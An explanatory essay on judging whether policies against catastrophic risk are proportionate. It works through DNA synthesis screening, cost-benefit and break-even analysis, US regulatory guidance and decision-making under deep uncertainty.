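# Proportionality of policies against catastrophic risk

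## What makes a measure against catastrophe disproportionate?

A measure against catastrophe is disproportionate if it does too little about the danger or imposes burdens that the protection does not justify. The philosopher Jonathan Birch asks that precautions do "just enough, without being excessive" (Birch (2024), in *Preparing for the next pandemic*). This test applies to any law, order, programme or restriction that a government adopts to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. The burdens of such measures vary widely. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) surveys proposals ranging from official commissioners for future generations, through taxes on hazardous research, to a world government with unprecedented surveillance of individual citizens.

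### An example: screening DNA orders

Laboratories can now work with a gene without a natural sample by sending its sequence to a company, which builds the DNA chemically and ships it. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and drugs, but enough pieces, correctly joined, also make a virus. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, which advocates compulsory screening, reports that synthesising the poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and that equivalent material now costs less than $1,000. To screen an order, the supplier compares it with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.

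A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Those suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screening system that a federal standards agency has verified. They must also confirm who the customer is, report flagged orders, in some cases to the FBI, and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rule can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy does not cover private buyers. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill still before Congress, would apply to every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United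 States, with damages of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a firm.

The European Union is considering compulsory screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders across its whole market. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), commissioned by the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio, estimates the costs and benefits. Laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks each account for about half the modelled risk. Compulsory screening would prevent almost all accidents in laboratories that lack approval to handle dangerous pathogens, and 35% of attacks (90% range 23% to 49%). It would cost an average of €660 million a year over ten years, made up of €310 million in lost research, €270 million for suppliers' screening, €69 million for researchers' compliance and less than €20 million for public administration.

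### What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as a cost

A catastrophe is an event that kills or ruins people on a very large scale, though definitions differ on how large. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions, which would include Covid-19 but exclude every terrorist attack to date. An existential catastrophe causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Some researchers hold that extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills most people, because it also prevents future generations from existing. Phillips-Robins finds that argument plausible but treats catastrophes and existential catastrophes together, reasoning that policies against one generally guard against the other. The distinction still matters for proportionality because a larger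 loss can justify a heavier measure.

Civil liberties are the freedoms that people hold against the state, such as privacy, free speech, free movement and free association. Most of them are qualified, which means that governments may restrict them for a good enough reason, as they did with movement during the Covid-19 lockdowns. International law also recognises a few absolute rights, including freedom from torture and from medical experimentation without consent. Birch holds that a precaution that violates an absolute right is disproportionate whatever it achieves. DNA screening restricts only qualified rights, mainly the privacy of people who buy genes, since companies must check who they are and may have to pass their names to the police.

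Innovation cost is the value of useful research and invention that a measure stops, slows or drives abroad. RAND attributes it to screeners rejecting harmless orders, rules deterring some researchers, and higher prices reducing the number of projects. Compliance staff at screening companies expected suppliers facing legal penalties to flag 0.5% to 4% of orders and release nearly all of them after review. RAND expects the three effects together to reduce orders in the EU by 0.6%. It values each lost order at €1,000, with a plausible range of €100 to €3,100.

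That sum combines delayed research with research that never happens, though a ban can lose far more than a delay. Suppose an invention would yield the same benefit every year indefinitely, and that future benefits count for 4% less with each year of waiting, the rate RAND uses. A permanent ban loses all of this benefit, while a one-year delay loses about 4% of it and a ten-year delay about a third. These figures hold only if the invention arrives after the wait. A research team that disbands, or a company that moves its laboratory abroad, turns a nominal delay into something closer to a ban, and RAND does not fully quantify such long-run effects. Delay can also be the purpose of a measure. IFP defends screening as a way to buy time until vaccines and protective equipment are good enough to blunt an attack.

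### The basic inequality

A measure pays if the fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss avoided, exceeds the sum of the money it costs, the liberty and innovation it takes away, and any new risk it creates. In symbols:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > M + F + I + N

Here p₀ is the chance of the catastrophe over some period without the measure, and p₁ is the chance with it. L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, M the money spent, F the value of lost freedom, I the value of lost innovation, and N the expected harm from new dangers. The left side is the expected benefit. Both sides must cover the same period and use the same unit, and it is hard to express a loss of privacy in the same unit as the other items.

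If a pandemic would cost Europe €1 trillion, a rule that costs €660 million a year breaks even once it lowers the annual probability of a pandemic by 0.066 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,500. RAND estimates the expected benefit of screening DNA orders by multiplying a 1% chance of an event about as harmful as Covid-19 in 2027 by the chance that such an event begins in the EU with a DNA order, the chance that screening stops it, and the harm it would cause.

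The right side of RAND's calculation has no entry for F. Its four cost categories are administration, researchers' compliance, suppliers' screening and lost research, so it leaves out the customer's privacy. The omission probably matters little here, because few EU residents will ever order a gene and the estimated net benefit averages €3.5 billion a year, or roughly €8 per resident. Leaving out privacy would be less safe for a measure that intruded on everybody's correspondence.

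N is easy to forget because it comes from the protective measure itself. IFP warns that a public list of suppliers that screen would also show an attacker which suppliers to approach instead. A rule that allows purchases only from certified companies carries some of the same risk, because buyers must be able to find out who is certified. Some analysts also worry about competition. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts regulatory capture, in which a rule comes to serve the firms it governs, among the risks of screening policy. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, reply that uniform standards put suppliers on an equal footing and that free screening software has made compliance cheaper. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that heads of American DNA companies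 signed an open letter supporting a compulsory rule. Their support suggests that their companies can bear the cost, though a small newcomer might not be able to.

### Comparing at the margin

A measure can be better than doing nothing and still be disproportionate. A strict rule might cost €5 billion and prevent €6 billion of expected harm, while a mild one costs €1 billion and prevents €5.5 billion. The strict rule's benefits exceed its costs by €1 billion, but a government that chooses it over the mild rule spends an extra €4 billion to prevent an extra €0.5 billion of harm. A proportionality test must therefore compare a measure with the next best one and weigh the additional benefit against the additional cost.

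RAND compares each option with current practice, but its figures can also be used for the marginal comparison. The milder alternative is a funding condition that would apply only to researchers with EU grants and their suppliers.

| Yearly average over ten years, € millions (RAND) | Funding condition | Compulsory for all | Extra from going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration and enforcement | 16 | 19 | 3 |
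| Researchers' compliance | 34 | 69 | 35 |
| Suppliers' screening | 37 | 270 | 233 |
| Lost research | 51 | 310 | 259 |
| **Total cost** | 140 | 660 | 520 |
| Fewer accidents | 550 | 1,800 | 1,250 |
| Fewer attacks | 370 | 2,300 | 1,930 |
| **Total benefit** | 920 | 4,100 | 3,180 |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. Moving from the funding condition to the compulsory rule costs €520 million and returns about €3.2 billion, or six euros for each euro spent, so on these numbers the stricter rule is worth the extra cost. The averages deserve more attention than RAND's headline annual net benefit of €4.6 billion, which is an estimate for 2036, when the market will be larger. The range around the ten-year average of €3.5 billion is also very wide, from a net loss of €0.4 billion to a gain of €14 billion.

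The next best measure may be of a different kind. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the American policy, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who thinks screening is necessary but vaccines and hospital preparedness need more money. Those would also help against natural pandemics. A government can pay for both, but better vaccines reduce the loss L from any one attack, and therefore the benefit of preventing it.

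### Three ways to fail

Some measures do not reduce the risk. IFP modelled an attacker who looks for a synthetic DNA supplier that does not screen orders, and found that patchy coverage gives almost no protection. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers changes little, and protection improves rapidly only above 50% or 60%. RAND similarly estimates that the funding condition stops just 6% of attacks. Its estimate of the total effect differs from IFP's because it also counts accidents, and a careless laboratory does not seek out suppliers that don't screen. Even a full mandate leaves gaps. In RAND's model, most of the attacks that still succeed use foreign suppliers, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom 王 quotes, points to orders too short for the American rule to cover. None of these estimates can be checked against past attacks, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA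 to build a bioweapon. A measure that does not reduce the risk may be too weak rather than too strict, and IFP responds to the problem of patchy coverage by calling for a mandate.

A measure that works can also be disproportionate if a milder one would work as well. The funding condition is milder than a mandate but does much less, so it does not show that the mandate is excessive. Milder versions of the mandate are more plausible alternatives. The U.S. Senate bill would exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer checks and allow faster review for universities with a good record. Cheaper checks may also help. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) describes an experiment in which Acelas and colleagues gave five language models and human screeners the same 41 customer profiles. The best model passed 90% of the checks, against about 80% for the humans, and the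 cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, including a person's review of the result. However, the models missed more warning signs about Chinese customers, who more often use personal email addresses. If cheaper checks prove reliable in practice, a law that required the expensive kind would be disproportionate, even though screening itself would not be.

A measure can also be disproportionate even if it works and no milder measure would work as well, because its burdens can still outweigh its benefits. A total ban on commercial DNA synthesis might well prevent more attacks than any screening rule, but it would also end a large part of vaccine and drug research. Even for screening, the costs exceed the benefits in about 7% of RAND's simulations, mostly because the danger turns out to be small.

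### Known probabilities and deep uncertainty

Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash fairly well because they have decades of data on millions of drivers. There are no comparable data for engineered pandemics. Decision theorists distinguish ordinary risk from deep uncertainty, in which the evidence does not support definite probabilities. Phillips-Robins traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King extend the point to pandemics and nuclear annihilation, and think people can tell stories about such events but cannot honestly give odds.

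Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between dangers that can be given a probability and those that cannot. He argued that people who refuse to put a number on a danger still have to act, and an observer can treat them as if they had assigned one. Someone who takes the New York subway while insisting that the chance of a terrorist attack is unknowable evidently thinks it very small. Phillips-Robins applies the argument to regulators, who must choose some policy and so cannot avoid an implicit estimate. Birch, by contrast, defends the scientific advisers to the British government who modelled a "reasonable worst-case scenario" early in the Covid-19 pandemic and declined to say how likely it was. Birch thinks that with so little evidence, a number would mostly have reflected the advisers' own prior opinions.

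Friedman's argument shows that a decision implies a probability, but not that the evidence favours that probability over one ten times smaller. For DNA screening, a tenfold difference could decide whether a compulsory rule has a net benefit. RAND took its 1% from a survey in which experts put the annual chance of a biological event on the scale of Covid-19 at 1.5%. If that estimate and RAND's other estimates of biological danger were too high by a factor of just over six, the rule's average net benefit would vanish. Only 7% of the simulations show a loss, but this is limited reassurance because that share also depends on the ranges the modellers chose.

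People who have to decide whether a measure is proportionate rely on three methods. Cost-benefit analysis expresses the measure's costs and benefits in money and weights each outcome by its probability, as Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley do when they estimate how much governments should spend to guard against catastrophe. Precautionary reasoning starts from the severity of the threat and calls for action before the evidence is conclusive. Courts apply a proportionality test, a fixed series of questions that a government must answer when it restricts a right. A judge can apply this test without estimating any probabilities.

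## How does cost-benefit analysis value a small chance of catastrophe?

Cost-benefit analysis requires a monetary value for the loss L, which in a catastrophe consists mostly of deaths. Governments value these deaths using the value of a statistical life, the amount a population will pay for small risk reductions that together save one life on average. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This figure describes only what people will pay to reduce small risks, not a sum for which anyone in the group has agreed to die.

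Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by surveying people or by observing how much they spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European ones on surveys. The U.S. Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

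These values come from ordinary accidents, and they may be too low for a catastrophe. British and American agencies have recommended a higher value for cancer deaths because cancer is a worse way to die than a car crash, and Shulman and Thornley think the same holds for nuclear winter and engineered plague. The legal scholar Livermore (2022) also points out in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that, in the case of extinction, adding up the statistical lives of everyone alive leaves out all the people who would have been born later.

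### Posner's case for doing the sum first

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments should estimate the costs and benefits of expensive defences against extreme dangers before adopting or rejecting them. One of his examples was a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that its collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and supposed that the chance of this accident was 1 in 10 million a year. The expected cost is then $60 million a year, so the experiments' benefits would have to exceed their ordinary expenses by more than that. The $600 trillion figure is deliberately low, at about $100,000 for each of the six billion people then alive.

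Posner also worked backwards from spending to the probability it implies, a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. If a government spends $6 million a year to remove a $600 trillion danger, it is acting as if the annual chance were 1 in 100 million. Officials who believe the chance is higher are spending too little. The method is useful when nobody trusts the probabilities enough to start from them. Posner treated the loss of civil liberties like any other cost, so a government could curtail them if the gain in safety was larger.

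### From a 17% risk to a 1% chance of death

Shulman and Thornley go further than Posner in working out what a government should buy. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, and they start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves about a 17% risk of at least one.

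To get from a century to a decade they assume a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of catastrophe in each decade is the same if none has happened before. If x is the risk per decade, then

1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ = 17%

and x is about 1.85%. Forecasters expect the world's population to stay under 9 billion until 2035, so an event that kills 5 billion kills at least five people in nine. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, each one's risk is 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. About 6% of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which brings the figure down to roughly 1%. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

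The ten-year risk estimate depends far more on AI than on nuclear war. It falls to about 0.8% without AI, but only to about 1.35% without nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimate the most speculative of the three. The nuclear estimate also looks weak, because it assumes that a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Shulman personally expects a milder nuclear winter, though with deaths still in the billions.

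All three inputs date from 2020. Some of the supporting evidence is older, including a survey at a 2008 conference, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic causes extinction before 2100. More recent forecasts differ a good deal. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070, and its forecasts implied a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen cuts the human population by at least a tenth before 2100. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and published in 2023, the median expert gave a 20% chance that some event kills at least a tenth of humanity before 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting ordinary events, gave 9% and 1%. An event that kills 5 billion people lies between those thresholds, so the superforecasters' estimates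 suggest a risk between 1% and 9%, well below 17%.

Newer evidence on AI, by contrast, suggests that the near-term risk may be higher. In a 2022 survey, machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2059. In a larger survey a year later, that date moved up to 2047, while the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster stayed at 5%. If most of the AI danger falls within the next twenty years, a constant hazard rate understates the risk in this decade. Together, the newer figures suggest that the overall risk estimate could be several times too high or too low.

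### What $400 billion would buy

The programme that Shulman and Thornley propose for the next ten years is mostly biodefence.

| Component | Ten-year cost, $ billions |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's 2023 biodefence plan, including vaccines and protective equipment, extended from five years to ten | 176.4 |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, to watch waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | 122.4 |
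| Measures against nuclear war | up to 10 |
| AI safety research and governance | up to 10 |
| A larger budget for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **319.6** |

They round this up to $400 billion. AI accounts for more than half of their estimated risk but receives about 3% of the money.

They expect the programme to reduce the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. They base this on judgment rather than data. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, which would remove more than a quarter of the risk.

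Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points over the decade. That is roughly 1 in 18,000 a year, close to the small risks that the value of a statistical life is meant for. Among 330 million people, the cut saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, against a cost of $400 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With a cut of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

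The case is weaker by the standards that American researchers apply to medical treatments. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, the 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At the more traditional $50,000, the cut would be worth half as much, and the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and has not kept up with prices and incomes since the mid-1990s. They also think many individual parts of the programme would pass even at that value.

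Shulman and Thornley's argument about pandemics also applies to catastrophes that kill far fewer than 5 billion people. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in the table cost about $30 billion a year. Since pandemics that bad have come roughly once a century, the measures would have to prevent almost one in five of them to justify that cost. Shulman and Thornley consider this easy to achieve. If they are wrong, there is little margin between the benefits and the cost, but this part of their case at least starts from how often such pandemics have occurred.

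### Do longtermist arguments overshoot?

Longtermists, who particularly want humanity's long-term future to go well, often base the case for preventing catastrophes on the future generations that extinction would rule out. Shulman and Thornley say this argument goes too far because it supports not only more spending on safety, but also imposing extreme burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

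Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and a measure lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. Counting only Americans alive today, the measure saves 330 lives in expectation, worth $3.3 billion at $10 million each. If future people count equally, it saves a million lives in expectation, worth $10 trillion, or about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. A government that accepted the second figure could justify paying researchers large salaries to avoid slightly risky technologies, or building underground colonies whose residents never leave. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of cures. Voters would not keep such a government in office, and Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democracy cannot base its policy on this longtermist argument.

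The conclusion follows from the view they describe, on which losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, but not from every view that gives future people some weight. A government that treated extinction as twice as bad as the deaths it causes would spend more on safety without sacrificing everything else. Discounting also prevents the overshoot. At 3% a year, saving a life valued at $10 million 500 years from now is worth less than $4 today. Longtermists usually object to discounting lives this way, but finance ministries do it routinely.

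Standard cost-benefit analysis can be demanding too. The $8.05 trillion benefit would justify spending about $2,400 a year per American for a decade, or nearly $10,000 a year for a family of four. Shulman and Thornley argue that policies based on willingness to pay rarely require people to pay much more than their own interests warrant. But wage premiums for risky jobs are poor evidence that voters would accept a tax of that size to prevent a catastrophe most of them expect never to happen.

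Shulman and Thornley add that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the cheapest measures provide most of the benefit. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping into the population and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation. Suppose also that safer research would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the overall risk from 1% to 0.5%, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25 percentage points. They expect most further spending to have similarly diminishing returns. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the chapter contains no measurements of how quickly returns fall.

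### The break-even price of liberty

Like RAND's cost estimate, Shulman and Thornley's leaves out lost liberty. The omission matters little because vaccines and wastewater sensors restrict almost nobody. For measures that restrict many people, analysts can use break-even analysis to calculate how large the loss of liberty would have to be to cancel the benefit.

Suppose a measure has the same $400 billion cost and achieves the same cut of 0.1 percentage points, but also restricts people's freedom and slows research. Calculated without intermediate rounding, the expected number of American lives saved is about 183,000. Valued at $10 million each, those lives are worth $1.83 trillion, or $1.43 trillion after subtracting the direct cost. That is about $430 per person per year for 330 million people over ten years. If the measure creates no new dangers, it has a net benefit as long as the average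 American's combined loss of liberty and innovation is worth less than that amount.

| Cut in ten-year risk, percentage points | Expected lives saved | Value at $10 million each | Break-even loss per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 917,000 | $9.2 trillion | $2,660 |
| 0.1 | 183,000 | $1.8 trillion | $430 |
| 0.05 | 92,000 | $920 billion | $160 |
| 0.022 | 40,000 | $400 billion | $0 |
| 0.01 | 18,000 | $180 billion | none: the measure already loses $66 |

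If the danger is ten times smaller and the measure removes the same share of it, the cut is only 0.01 points. The measure's direct cost then exceeds its benefit, even before counting any loss of liberty. A law that cost the state almost nothing to run could still pass, but only if the average person's loss stayed below about $56 a year. The result also depends on the other assumptions. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious choices ($7 million per life, with benefits delayed ten years and discounted at 7%), the break-even price for the 0.1-point cut falls from $430 to about $75, or to a little over $100 if the yearly losses are discounted too.

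A loss of $430 a year is slightly more than a dollar a day. Many people might accept a bag search for that amount but refuse to let officials read their messages. Surveys of how people trade liberty for safety give some evidence of what they would accept. The average also doesn't show who bears the burden. If a measure restricts only 1% of the population, the break-even price is about $43,000 a year for each of them, and cost-benefit analysis itself has no rule against concentrating the burden on so few people. Innovation is also hard to price, because economic models of AI risk differ widely on how much growth is worth giving up for safety.

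### Homeland security and 1,667 bombs a year

*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) applies break-even analysis to an existing protective programme. It calculates the benefit by multiplying the probability of a successful attack without the new measures, the losses from such an attack, and the share of the risk that the measures remove. It then compares this benefit with the cost of the measures.

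For the cost they took the annual increase in American security spending since the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was $75 billion by 2009. It consisted of $50 billion in federal homeland security spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion spent by states and cities. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed half the risk, and generously credited the new spending with removing another 45 percentage points. They then asked how often attacks would have to occur for the spending to break even. For an attack causing $100 million in damage, a high estimate for something like the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010, the answer is

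$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

or more than four a day. Mueller and Stewart describe these as attacks that the spending would have to prevent or protect against. By their own formula, 1,667 is the number that would succeed without the measures, and the new spending would need to stop 45% of them, or 750. The conclusion hardly changes, since nothing close to 750 such attacks a year was in prospect.

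The larger the attacks, the fewer are needed for the spending to break even. It would break even with about 33 attacks a year like the London bombings of 2005, or roughly one a year like the September 11 attacks of 2001. For a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York, with losses of $5 trillion, one every thirty years would be enough.

Critics could object that the headline figure gives little weight to rare attacks with mass casualties, which are the main reason to fear terrorism. Considering one size of attack at a time also understates the total danger. Even if the threat combined a London-type attack every year, another 11 September every decade and a nuclear bomb in a city every century, the new measures would have a benefit of about $34 billion a year, less than half their cost. Mueller and Stewart also reply that anyone who considers nuclear terrorism likely should spend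 the money on preventing it, since guards and barriers at thousands of ordinary buildings do little to stop an attack of that kind.

The objection has more force against the upper limit of $5 trillion. A catastrophe of the kind Shulman and Thornley have in mind would kill 183 million Americans, a loss of nearly $1,300 trillion even at $7 million a life. If homeland security spending removed 45% of that risk, it would break even at an annual probability of about 1 in 7,700. There is little reason to think that airport scanners remove 45% of the risk of an engineered pandemic, so this does not vindicate the spending. The two studies can use the same arithmetic and reach opposite recommendations because Mueller and Stewart had decades of data on attacks that usually killed few people, while Shulman and Thornley are concerned with an event that has never happened.

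Mueller and Stewart's analysis also leaves out costs that would strengthen their conclusion. They list $10 billion a year in passenger delays at airports and cite an estimate of 500 extra road deaths a year because travellers drive short distances to avoid the queues, but they include neither in the $75 billion. Their tables also include no price for the loss of privacy or freedom.

### Why worthwhile projects may not add up

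Each of these studies judges a single programme. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can go wrong when a society faces several dangers at once, because projects that are each worth doing alone may not be worth doing together. In their model, catastrophes arrive at random and each one destroys a fraction of what people consume. Society can eliminate a danger by permanently giving up a fixed fraction τ of its consumption. The most people would give up to be rid of that one danger is a fraction w. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves every project for which w is greater than τ.

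Martin and Pindyck's rule is to choose the set of projects that maximises

(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s)

where B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1 for each project in the set. The number η, which is greater than 1 here, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Benefits add up in this formula while costs multiply, so costs can overtake benefits as the list grows.

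Suppose there are three identical dangers. People would give up 20% of their consumption to eliminate any one of them, each costs 15% to eliminate, and η is 2.

| Dangers eliminated | Most that people would give up | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 15% |
| Two | 33% | 28% |
| Three | 43% | 39% |

Each of the three projects passes a cost-benefit test on its own, and doing all three is better than doing none. But the third adds almost 11 percentage points to the cost and less than 10 to what people would pay, so society should stop after two. Each project leaves people poorer, which makes paying for another hurt more.

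This effect is negligible for small projects. The $400 billion programme costs $40 billion a year, little more than 0.1% of American output, and a government could fund many programmes of that size with the effect still negligible. It matters when people want to combine several sweeping measures, each of which would lower living standards by several per cent. Showing that each measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own would not justify adopting all of them.

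### What American agencies must do now

Circular A-4 is the White House guidance on how American agencies should analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. The Biden administration revised it in November 2023, and the new version covered proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. The revision replaced discount rates of 3% and 7% with a single rate of 2%. For effects in the distant future, the rate fell gradually to 1.1%, according to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. An order by President Trump on 31 January 2025 revoked the revision and restored the 2003 text.

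Agencies must therefore once again report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The threshold for a full analysis is also back to an annual effect on the economy of $100 million, after the Biden administration doubled it (Graham and Noe, 2026). The 2003 Circular gives priority to benefits for Americans but also lets agencies report effects on other countries. When an agency cannot put a price on an effect, the Circular recommends a break-even calculation like the one for liberty above.

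The discount rate strongly affects the value of preventing losses far in the future. Preventing a $1 trillion loss fifty years from now is worth $372 billion today at 2%, $228 billion at 3% and $34 billion at 7%. Graham, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under George W. Bush, and Noe expect future administrations to require several rates again, though perhaps not 3% and 7%. They also expect rates that decline over time to become more common, and note that the 2003 guidance already lets agencies present them alongside the required rates.

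Circular A-4 covers regulations, but most of Shulman and Thornley's programme is federal spending, which Circular A-94 covers. The Biden administration revised Circular A-94 along similar lines. According to Robinson's *Guidance is not enough*, the Trump administration had left that revision in place when the article went to press in 2025. The same programme could therefore look better or worse depending on whether the government bought it or required companies to provide it.

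Better guidance would not guarantee better analysis. Graham and Noe cite a study of 106 major rules issued between 2010 and 2013, only two of which had fully quantified costs and benefits. Phillips-Robins proposed amending the Circular to have agencies facing catastrophic risks provide both numbers and a detailed written justification. The justification is a safeguard for cases where the result depends on a tiny, uncertain probability of an immense loss.

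### Livermore's institutional objection

Livermore thinks such improvements in method would help but would not address the main problem. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that Graham once ran, reviews the rules that agencies propose, so it usually has nothing to review when an agency proposes nothing. Its review can restrain an agency that regulates too much, but most catastrophic risks grow because governments fail to act, and nobody has to show that the benefits of doing nothing exceed the costs.

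Some economists would answer that agencies need restraint more than encouragement, since officials seek bigger budgets and established companies welcome rules that burden their competitors. Livermore accepts that both happen but doubts that they make agencies overactive in general. Officials' pay does not rise with their budgets, and companies also lobby to avoid regulation. Courts can strike down a rule that took an agency years to write, but they rarely force an agency to issue one.

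Livermore sees particular reasons why catastrophic risks are neglected. Responsibility for pandemics was split among many agencies before Covid-19, and no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI or bioengineering when Livermore wrote in 2022. Most of the people at risk live abroad or have not been born, so they cannot vote. The risks also build up over periods much longer than a term of office. A one-in-a-million annual chance of an asteroid strike is negligible within any term, but over 50,000 years it adds up to about 5%.

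Homeland security doesn't fit this account well, because the government did a great deal there, though without much analysis. Mueller and Stewart found no cost-benefit study of the airport body scanners that were to cost $1.2 billion a year, although government auditors had called for one. When the Department of Homeland Security was asked for a full study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, it replied that the study would place "significant burdens on agency resources." Fear after a vivid attack can lead to too much protection as easily as inattention leads to too little, and a requirement to compare costs and benefits at the start could correct both mistakes.

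Livermore's remedy is a Catastrophic Risk Review led by OIRA. Officials from across the government would identify extreme dangers, invite public comment and look for responses whose benefits exceed their costs, including research subsidies and new laws as well as regulations. OIRA has done similar work before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public letters urging them to act or to reconsider existing rules, one of which helped bring about trans-fat labelling on food. Under Barack Obama, it oversaw a search for outdated rules that produced several hundred proposed reforms. Livermore concedes that such exercises can divert agencies from more valuable work, and wants Congress to provide extra money for the review. OIRA had 58 full-time staff in the 2025 fiscal year, who already have to review significant regulations from the entire executive branch.

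## What can be decided when nobody knows the probability?

Shulman and Thornley judged that their programme would lower the ten-year risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the true reduction is half that, the benefit is also halved, so a reader can allow for the error. Errors are harder to allow for in some other calculations about catastrophe, because the results depend almost entirely on the very worst outcomes, which are so rare that nobody has data on them. In those calculations, a small change in an assumption can turn a modest benefit into an infinite one.

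### The dismal theorem

About 95% of American men are between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3 tall, and none reaches nine feet. Share prices behave differently, as Phillips-Robins points out. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%. A normal distribution (the bell curve that heights follow) with the same average and spread would have produced a maximum of about 16%. Statisticians say that share prices have a fat tail. Pandemics, wars and earthquakes also have fat tails, with a few giant events outweighing all the others.

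*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed how a fat tail can make a cost-benefit analysis break down. It considers how much people today would give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the distant future. They would give up more if they expected the future to be poor, because an extra unit is worth more to people who have less. Economists often assume that the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/c^η, where c is consumption and η is the same number as in Martin and Pindyck's rule. If η is 2, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves.

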